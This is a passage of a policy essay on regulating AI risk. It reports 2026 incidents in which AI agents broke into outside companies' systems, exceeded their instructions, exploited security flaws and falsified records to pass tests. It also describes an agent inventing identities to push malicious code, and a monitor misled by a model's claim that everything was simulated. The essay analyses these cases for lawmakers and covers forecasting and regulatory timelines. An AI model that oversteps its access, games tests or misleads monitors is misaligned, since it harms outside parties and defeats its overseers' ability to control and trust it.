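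Other tests have produced similar results. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An agent in the institute's tests invented several human identities to persuade a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

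### Misaligned or just badly configured?

Many commentators object to calling these agents "rogue". Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli compares them to a child who works out a hotel's Wi-Fi password. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The most important point for lawyers is the researcher Johannes Klingebiel's, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the word lets a company blame its model for an experiment the company got wrong.

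The critics are right that OpenAI is responsible, because it chose the tasks, launched tens of thousands of agents and restarted the tests after a warning. The agents' behavior does not remove that responsibility, just as a chemical company would be liable for a gas leak.

Bad configuration is a weaker explanation of what the agents did. It explains how they could reach Hugging Face, but OpenAI had told them which method to use, and some of them wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. The agents also exploited security flaws to get past OpenAI's barriers, though these were inadequate. The explanation works better for Claude, because nobody had told it which systems were off limits. But the reruns suggest that better instructions would have done much more to stop Opus 4.7 than Mythos 5.

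Calling an agent misaligned doesn't require deciding whether it can want anything. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators didn't intend. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human terms on practical grounds. People say that Amazon "wants" something because it helps them predict what the company will do. Similarly, an observer who expected agents to behave somewhat like people would have been less surprised when they formed teams and made sacrifices for one another. But such language can also suggest hatred or a desire for freedom, and these investigations found no evidence of either.

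### How much developers can fix

Anthropic's later models behaved better in simulations of the incidents. In a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake, so it is unclear how they would behave if they thought real people could get hurt.

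Anthropic plausibly suggests that part of the cause is reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score in training. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a simplified copy of the Hugging Face situation. It carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. If reward hacking is an important cause, developers can reduce the danger by removing training tasks that reward cheating.

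Developers can also train for restraint directly. Anthropic has exercises in which the task is impossible and the model is rewarded only for accepting that. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these exercises and one without. It released the version without them, which employees found much more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. This supports Barnett's view that ordinary training can improve alignment, but it also shows that a developer can have a helpful method and decide not to use it.

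AI might also do some of the alignment research, as Shlegeris suggested. If this worked on frontier models, alignment research could speed up along with the rest of AI research, which would weaken the argument that capabilities must advance faster than alignment. But the work would probably be easiest to automate for faults that people have already identified and can measure. Anthropic had not been closely tracking biased reasoning until it investigated Mythos 5, so a team working only on known faults could easily have missed this fault.

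An AI supervisor can accept a bad excuse for an action, even though judging the action may be easier than thinking of it. This matters for Barnett's chain, and it has already happened. Anthropic gave an AI monitor the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. When researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Like Mythos 5 itself, the monitor had accepted the claim that everything was simulated.

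### Misuse and careless deployment

Alignment is a property of a model, but many disasters would depend on the people and systems around it. A perfectly obedient model would help a criminal who got past its safeguards, and it could do damage if its operator gave it the wrong target. Under a law that concentrated on alignment, regulators could therefore certify a model as safe without looking closely enough at how people used it.

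The 2026 incidents give this objection considerable support. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. The filters on its public models would have blocked the three it has studied in depth. To prevent a repeat, legislators could start by requiring secure test environments and monitoring, without waiting for progress in alignment.

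Behaviour that looks aligned in a single model can be harmful in a group. The agents on the message board shared discoveries freely, took on work that didn't benefit their own tasks and sometimes gave up their chance of success to help others. Such helpfulness would be good in one agent working for one user, but here it helped turn hundreds of separate failures into an organised attack. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have contributed, but the investigation did not cover this.

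Advocates of precaution can accept all this, because their argument only requires misalignment to be one serious danger among others. Brakes are worth requiring for the same reason, even though they don't stop drunk driving. Advocates can add that the other safeguards depend partly on alignment. The agents at OpenAI attacked their own test environment, and Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor. A more capable misaligned model would put more strain on every safeguard around it. Secure environments therefore reduce the need for alignment today, but they don't justify ignoring it.

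### A test that a court could apply

If a law banned the release of any model that was not aligned, a company would need to know what to measure, and a court would need a way to check. Anthropic's simulations show how hard this would be. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave a closed test environment | Attack on a simulated Hugging Face |
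|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 | 0 |

A legal limit of 30 per cent would allow Sonnet 4.6 and prohibit Mythos 5.1 if it were applied to the hacking exercise, and do the reverse if it were applied to the closed-environment test. Every model would pass the Hugging Face test, including Mythos 5, which had already broken into real systems. The percentages also depend on the details of the test. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact ranking.

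Passing every existing test would not prove that a model is safe either. Before it released Mythos 5, Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Its tests did not reveal misalignment this severe. If a law listed approved tests, developers would also know what to train for, and models could learn to pass those tests without becoming safer in general.

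Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by regulating something narrower than alignment, such as unauthorised access to computers. They could prohibit it, require developers to test for it and make developers liable when it happens. Courts already judge whether an engineer or a doctor took reasonable care, although no single measurement defines it. Desai and Riedl (2026) take a related approach in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They use the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, to identify what could go wrong with AI agents, and then ask how computer science could prevent it. Agency law has long dealt with whether an agent was authorised to act, which Opus 4.7 failed to check.

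These replies work well for harms that a court can examine afterwards, but less well for the irreversible harm that motivates precautionary rules. To prevent that harm, legislators must act before it occurs, on an uncertain judgement about alignment. A limit on computing power lets them do so without defining alignment, but if the limit is supposed to end once alignment is "solved", somebody would still have to decide when that had happened.

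Whoever decided would also need access to the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal risk report and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic removed nothing from their review and has since promised METR much wider access for its investigation of the four break-ins. But a legal standard would be weak if the company it applied to could choose what the assessors saw.

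### Whose intentions count

An aligned system is supposed to follow the intentions of its developers and users, who often disagree. An employer might want an AI assistant to report what its staff are saying about a union, while the staff want it to keep their conversations private. Engineers can make the assistant more obedient to either side without settling which side should prevail. Critics therefore worry that a law requiring "aligned" AI would hand a political decision to engineers, or to whichever officials wrote the definition.

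Barnett thinks the usual preference for human values over those of AI systems is largely arbitrary. Since he expects misaligned AIs to be conscious and to share many human moral concepts, he would be willing to give them legal rights and some control over the future. Most legislators would reject that, but if they passed a law to protect human control, they would still be taking a side in the dispute.

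The 2026 incidents did not involve any such dispute. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face wanted OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face's systems, and nobody else had asked for it. A government could require developers to prevent such attacks without first agreeing on a theory of justice, just as it can prohibit burglary when citizens disagree about taxes. Regulation is politically harder for systems that make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or which speech a platform removes.

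How persistent an AI system should be is a less obvious political choice. When Anthropic chose between the two versions of Mythos 5, it thought that users would prefer the more usable one. Users would get most of the benefit of a model that doesn't give up easily, but some of the risk would fall on outsiders who had no say in the decision, such as the security company whose database the model entered. Governments often regulate when a company and its customers can impose risks on other people, and they can do so here without writing a complete list of values for AI.

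### From present systems to much stronger ones

The evidence of 2026 shows that frontier models can recognise a limit and still cross it, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use. The worst cases came from long hacking exercises with weakened safeguards, and many of the tasks were impossible. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that did not come from hacking tests, and found no others that were similarly serious or worse. It used Claude to review the suspicious transcripts, so it may have missed some incidents, but behaviour this serious seems to have been rare.

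The models also appear to have kept to their tasks. Anthropic found no sign of other goals and no attempt to hide anything. The agents at OpenAI did falsify records, but they did so to pass a test. None of this resembles a system with a secret goal of replacing humanity, and the incidents fall well short of proving that such systems exist.

Assuming that models will outgrow the problem would be just as hasty. Of 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack during its busiest hour, 66 expressed a broader interest in acquiring credentials or shared infrastructure, according to an AI classification that the investigators did not have time to check carefully. Credentials and infrastructure are useful for almost any task, so a much more capable system that was determined to succeed could try to gain power even if its only goal was a good score. This is an old argument in AI safety, and the incident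 is a real example of its early steps.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra calls the incident "a major warning shot". She felt that it was more than halfway from the cheating she had seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This was a personal impression, and no scale exists for measuring that distance. Models have become more ambitious in pursuing a task and better at working together, but an agent that breaks into a company to pass a test would still need different plans and far greater abilities to overpower a government.

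More capable models may also be harder to check. Anthropic expects that models will get better at recognising tests, and that their actions may eventually become too sophisticated to simulate realistically. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Falling rates of misbehaviour in simulations will therefore be less reassuring for stronger models, unless researchers find a way to measure alignment that a model can't recognise or influence.

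Anthropic thinks current training methods can probably correct the faults it found in Claude. It also calls the robust alignment of extremely powerful models an unsolved technical challenge, and gives this as one reason for pacing. These judgements are compatible, and together they give legislators a fairly strong basis for rules on how companies test and contain their current models. A ban on much stronger models also depends on the claim that developers won't learn to align them in time, which no experiment on current models can establish.

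## Whether forecasts of catastrophe are reliable enough to guide policy

People often turn to probabilities when experiments can't settle a question. Irving puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent and MIRI puts it at more than 90, and either forecast would justify extraordinary measures if officials could rely on it. Even a 10 per cent chance over a few decades would make AI a top priority for any government.

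*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that officials should not base policy on such figures. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind researchers or companies making these forecasts. But a government has to explain itself to the people it restricts, and in their view a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who stops a company from releasing a model openly owes a reason, and if that reason is a probability, the forecaster has to explain it.

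### Where a probability could come from

Car insurers estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have tried substitutes, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that no event has a perfect reference class, but think any war or election has a better one than extinction caused by AI.

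A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended a human civilisation, yet scientists can estimate the chance that one will. Thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as asteroids get bigger, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with the human brain, but those estimates don't help predict whether people could control it.

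Even a large data set may not be enough to forecast extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses data on more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human race gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists cause extinction within 50 years. Titotal argues that nobody should believe this figure, because the pattern would have to hold far beyond any attack on record. If the line on a graph of the pattern curved down very slightly, the chance could be a thousand times smaller.

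Forecasts of AI catastrophe must therefore rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers close to zero.

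The wording of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median answer was 2 per cent. It then gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. This doesn't show that experts' estimates are equally sensitive to wording, but a politician who cites a poll about extinction should know how the pollster worded the question.

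### Why track records don't help much

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record, which people often rely on, is a poor guide to how well they predict very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, but under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the other had the better score.

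These figures are for two forecasters who answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, because luck on the easy ones would cancel out. That is still far more than anyone could answer in a career, so the conclusion still holds.

The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who calls an event impossible if it then happens, which could push unsure forecasters towards high numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety. They admit that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low, but they leave those out because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others. That may be fair in a debate, but an official who wants the most accurate estimate would need to consider both kinds of bias.

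Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer on the White House's AI Action Plan, argues that imposing a speculative belief on millions of people requires more confidence than acting on it privately. Someone who changes careers because of such a belief mostly risks their own time and money. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 per cent or more. But he thinks a model is unlikely to turn on humanity by itself, and he fears that early regulation could lock society into a bad arrangement.

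Ball's standard is reasonable, but it leaves open how much more confidence a government needs. It also applies to developers. A company that builds superintelligence because it expects things to go well is also acting on a speculative belief, and if it is wrong, millions of people who never agreed to the risk would suffer the consequences.

### In defence of forecasting

Molly Hickman, who then worked for Metaculus, pointed out in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who reject probabilities still make forecasts, only in vaguer words. When an intelligence analyst asked 23 NATO officers what common phrases about likelihood meant to them, their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss what to do if the risk is "negligible", and a reader can't tell whether that means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

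Her best example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the winter of 2021–22, newspapers published confident articles both predicting and dismissing an invasion. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34 per cent in mid-December, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. An official who followed the forecasts would have seen the danger rising, even though no earlier crisis was quite like this one.

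The example supports forecasting in general better than it supports forecasts of extinction, because countries have invaded one another many times and everyone found out within weeks whether this forecast was right. But Hickman thinks the exact figure matters less than what people learn by producing it. Suppose AI helps someone shut down the American power grid for a day. A forecaster who expected such an attack has little reason to change their estimate of the risk of extinction, while one who thought it almost impossible should raise theirs a lot. Forecasters who record such expectations in advance can find out whose view of the world is proving wrong before any catastrophe happens.

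Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader of their essay raised a more basic objection, asking how they can know this if nobody can estimate that risk. An unreliable estimate might be too high or too low, so its unreliability doesn't favor inaction over action. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Their appeal to the burden of proof determines who has to justify a law, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

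A legislature needs to know how much a law would reduce the risk, and a single probability of catastrophe doesn't show that. Scientists can calculate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, but AI has no obvious equivalent, because companies work on making their products controllable whether or not a law requires it. One forecaster may say 10 per cent on the assumption that governments will step in, while another may give the same figure on the assumption that they won't. Some decisions don't depend on a precise figure, but anyone who uses one should first check what the forecaster assumed.

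### The critics' own forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will change society over decades has trouble meeting the standard they set for others. They use electricity and the internet as a reference class, but choosing that class takes judgement. Their opponents think it is the wrong one because neither technology could do research on improving itself. Their account of how technology spreads explains why change might be slow, but it doesn't provide a date, and nobody can check the prediction until decades have passed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Each side relies on a worldview that the other can reasonably reject.

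The forecast in "AI as Normal Technology" that change will take decades can be defended in two ways. It has no probability attached, so it can't be accused of false precision, and the paper doesn't use it to justify state restrictions on anyone. Without a probability, though, a worried official can't tell how likely much faster change is. The second defence is stronger, but the forecast still affects the paper's advice. The paper favours openly available models partly because of its forecast that AI will be normal, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it. Parts of the paper's view are easier to check, such as how many people use AI at work, and those parts deserve more weight than the timescale of decades.

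### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The most famous forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI going from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but said their median dates, by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later, a difference many journalists missed.

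AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the median AGI timelines of two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. They define AGI as AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, which is close to superintelligence.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
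|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About 18 months earlier than before | About 18 months earlier than before |

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the expected date for fully automated programming three to five years later than the group's previous forecast. The forecasters attributed the change more to better modelling than to new evidence. Their old model had ignored how research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and it contained a bug that exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research.

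Progress in 2025 was slightly slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. For example, they had expected AI to score 85 per cent on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, grew slightly faster than they had predicted. They were grading their own predictions, but they published each one so that others could check the results. The grades cover only the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research, so they can't show whether its takeoff is realistic.

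*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved its forecast dates earlier again because programming agents had improved faster than expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August the forecasts had hardly changed and the team was somewhat more confident in them.

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of that happening by November at under 4 per cent. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will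 beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. The top of that range implies a median in 2027, earlier than either forecaster's median when they published the scenario.

An outcome with a 4 per cent chance sometimes happens, but it could also mean that the model was missing something important. The team looked for such a fault and reached no firm conclusion. Their new dates come from several methods, which give answers from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. The agreement between these methods is only limited reassurance, because several of them rely on METR's estimate or on other data from Anthropic, and an error there would shift their answers together. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He worried that some people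 were overreacting, and advised against any plan that would work only if the crucial events came in 2027, or only if they came later.

A law tied to these medians would have become looser in January, mostly because of a mathematical correction, and stricter in November, mostly because of a single report. But Kokotajlo's published medians from April 2025 to January 2026 were all within about three years of one another. Legislatures often take that long to pass a law and set up an agency to enforce it, so the revisions mattered less for policy than the headlines suggested.

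### Christiano's warnings

According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Paul Christiano, who defined slow takeoff in 2018, opened a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the American army. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He also saw "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months".

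Days later, in *Paul Christiano*, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) more figures. He said the danger was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if they did not slow down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

Journalists dropped some of this caution in their headlines. Christiano had compared two round numbers to convey a rough size, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gives a single estimate. Christiano had also told his audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death "for most people in this room", which the headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, extends to every reader. Narayanan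 and Kapoor had complained in 2024 that experts turn vague fears into precise numbers and politicians turn the numbers back into vague fears, but in this case journalists supplied some of the precision.

Christiano's estimates deserve attention because he has worked on alignment for years, including at OpenAI and in government, and because he separates what might happen if developers slow down from what might happen if they don't. His expertise makes his estimates better informed than most, but they are still personal judgements, and there is no reference class of similar past cases to check them against.

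### Forecasts that people have scored

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that the "rapid take-off" story had failed. He argued on X that no company's model had improved itself and left the others behind, and that the leading models performed similarly. He described the market fairly, but it was too early to rule out a fast takeoff. Even *AI 2027*, one of the fastest forecasts, didn't have AI taking over AI research until 2027, so both sides had predicted no takeoff in 2025. METR's later finding at Anthropic doesn't prove that a fast takeoff is coming, but it makes it hard to argue that events have ruled one out.

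Like Sacks, most forecasters of that period underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecast, higher than most, was that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

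Some expectations of slow change held up in Todd's results. Most forecasters thought AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right, as Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect. The largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and AI improves fastest. The forecasts also weren't independent. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so one wrong guess about the trend could have made many predictions wrong at once. People who have underestimated progress for 18 months may now overestimate it.

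Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who insisted on using extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because specialists usually forecast worse than trained generalists. Todd's finding that the experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters counts against this argument. The superforecasters' low estimate for extinction may depend partly on an expectation that AI would improve slowly. If so, they have a reason to raise it. But the experts' better record on benchmarks doesn't show that they are right about extinction, which involves questions that benchmarks don't test.

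### From capability to catastrophe

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts forecasts of measurable milestones because people can score them and learn which forecasters to trust. The main difficulty with such forecasts is choosing a milestone that matters. When the paper was written, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by scores on graduate exams.

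Christiano's estimates show the limits of checking forecasts of catastrophe against outcomes. He puts the chance of superintelligence over the next year at one third and the risk of an AI takeover significantly above 10 per cent. If nearly all of that risk comes from superintelligence, these estimates imply that the chance of a takeover, if superintelligence arrives, is more than about 30 per cent. By November 2027, people will know whether superintelligence has arrived, but one result can't do much to confirm or refute an estimate of one third. If it hasn't arrived, they will have learned nothing about the 30 per cent estimate. If it has arrived and AI has taken over, nobody will be able to change the policy.

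A legislator who hears that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent can ask for the separate estimates behind that figure. Forecasters have a record, though a poor one, of predicting how soon a capable enough system will exist. The legislator can directly examine the experiments and arguments about whether such a system would be misaligned and whether, if it were, it could overpower people.

Splitting a forecast in this way can make the final probability too low if the steps are linked. In 2015, as titotal recounts, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by dividing the contest into stages and assuming a 50 per cent chance of surviving each. But a candidate who gets through the first stages probably has strengths that help with the rest, so the later chances should have been higher. The steps towards an AI catastrophe may be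 linked in the same way, since a developer who rushes to build a system first may also skimp on aligning it and on securing the computers it runs on.

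## How much warning governments would have

A legislator who distrusts every forecast might wait for clear evidence of danger before acting. That works only if the warning time, the time between clear evidence and when it is too late to act, is longer than the government needs to respond. The warning premise is that it would be shorter. We can test this premise by comparing how quickly AI progresses with how quickly governments act.

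### What happens during two years of law-making

Suppose that a law takes 24 months from first draft to enforcement, which is quick for a major law. METR's time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. METR's original estimate, in early 2025, was about seven months, and a doubling time of 12 months would be a marked slowdown. Starting from today's best public horizon of 27 hours, each rate gives a very different picture by the time the law takes effect:

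| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | What a 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | About a hundredfold | About 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work |
| 7 months | About elevenfold | About 290 hours, or seven weeks |
| 12 months | Fourfold | 108 hours, or less than three weeks |

The same arithmetic shows when legislators would have to start. If a capability doubles every 12 months, they can wait until it reaches a quarter of the level that worries them. If it doubles every 3.6 months, they have to start at 1 per cent of that level, when the system probably looks harmless, so they would be relying on a forecast.

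A model that can handle tasks a hundred times as long isn't necessarily a hundred times as dangerous, because the longer tasks might be harmless ones, such as translating longer books. Some harms, such as a chatbot giving bad advice to someone in distress, don't require long tasks. Others require materials and laboratories, which a model doesn't gain by handling longer tasks. Danger could also stay close to zero for years and then jump when a system passes some threshold. The example therefore measures only how outdated a law's assumptions about AI could be when enforcement starts, and it assumes that the trend lasts another two years.

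### What each side assumes

The camps disagree about how long AI would take to go from harmless to dangerous and what people would see along the way. The policy writer Anton Leicht takes a position between the extremes in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, where he expects years of upheaval between human-level AI and superintelligence. Few people on any side say how long a government needs to respond, so the last column mostly gives the time their proposals imply.

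| Camp | Time from harmless to dangerous | What would show first | Time needed to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and others who want a ban | Unknown, possibly very short | Perhaps nothing clear, because a capable system could behave well in tests | More than a clear warning would leave, so the "off switch" must exist beforehand |
| AI Futures Project | Within about a year of full automation of programming, in the *AI 2027* scenario | Faster progress inside the laboratories | Many years, hence the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 |
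| Leicht | Probably years | Job losses, international tension and many alarms at once | Years of preparation, begun before the upheaval |
| Normal-technology camp | Decades | Accidents and misuse as products spread | A few years for each rule, with time to correct mistakes |

Governments' responses to AI so far provide some evidence for that last column. The European Union wrote a binding law, while the United States got promises from companies.

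### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems by how risky their uses are. It also has a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Most of the dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the act, with no chapter on general-purpose models |
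| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT while negotiations continue |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final law, which includes the new chapter |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin, without fines |
| August 2026 | Most of the act applies and enforcement begins |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems begin, 16 months later than planned |
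| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside other products begin |

The first duties for general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. Something that doubled every seven months would have grown about 24-fold in that time. Counting from the 2021 proposal gives more than four years and more than 150-fold growth, but that is a less fair measure because ChatGPT did not exist yet. The slow process let legislators add the new chapter to a bill they were already negotiating. If they had finished in 2022, they would have had to reopen the law.

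Passing the act was only part of the delay. Companies also need technical standards that spell out how to comply, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. They missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. As of that month, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it pointed companies to a code of practice instead. An emergency law might also have to wait for standards like these, even if it passed in a week.

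The EU moved much faster when it wanted to postpone its own rules. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and the Council gave final approval about seven months later, on 29 June 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The same law bans AI systems that generate nude images of real people from December 2026. So European legislators can act within about a year when a deadline forces them to, or when a harm is narrow and easy to recognise. Neither condition would obviously hold for a general-purpose model that was slowly becoming dangerous.

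Some critics object to the act's content rather than its slow pace. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gave the EU more time. On that view, a faster process would have brought the same mistakes into force sooner.

### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and the American response took weeks. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. Despite its name, the Accord covers today's models. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

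*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. First, companies should monitor their frontier models' capabilities and alignment in training and in use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that any faults get fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor makes a separate assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

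All of this is voluntary. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. According to the text, legislation may eventually make sense.

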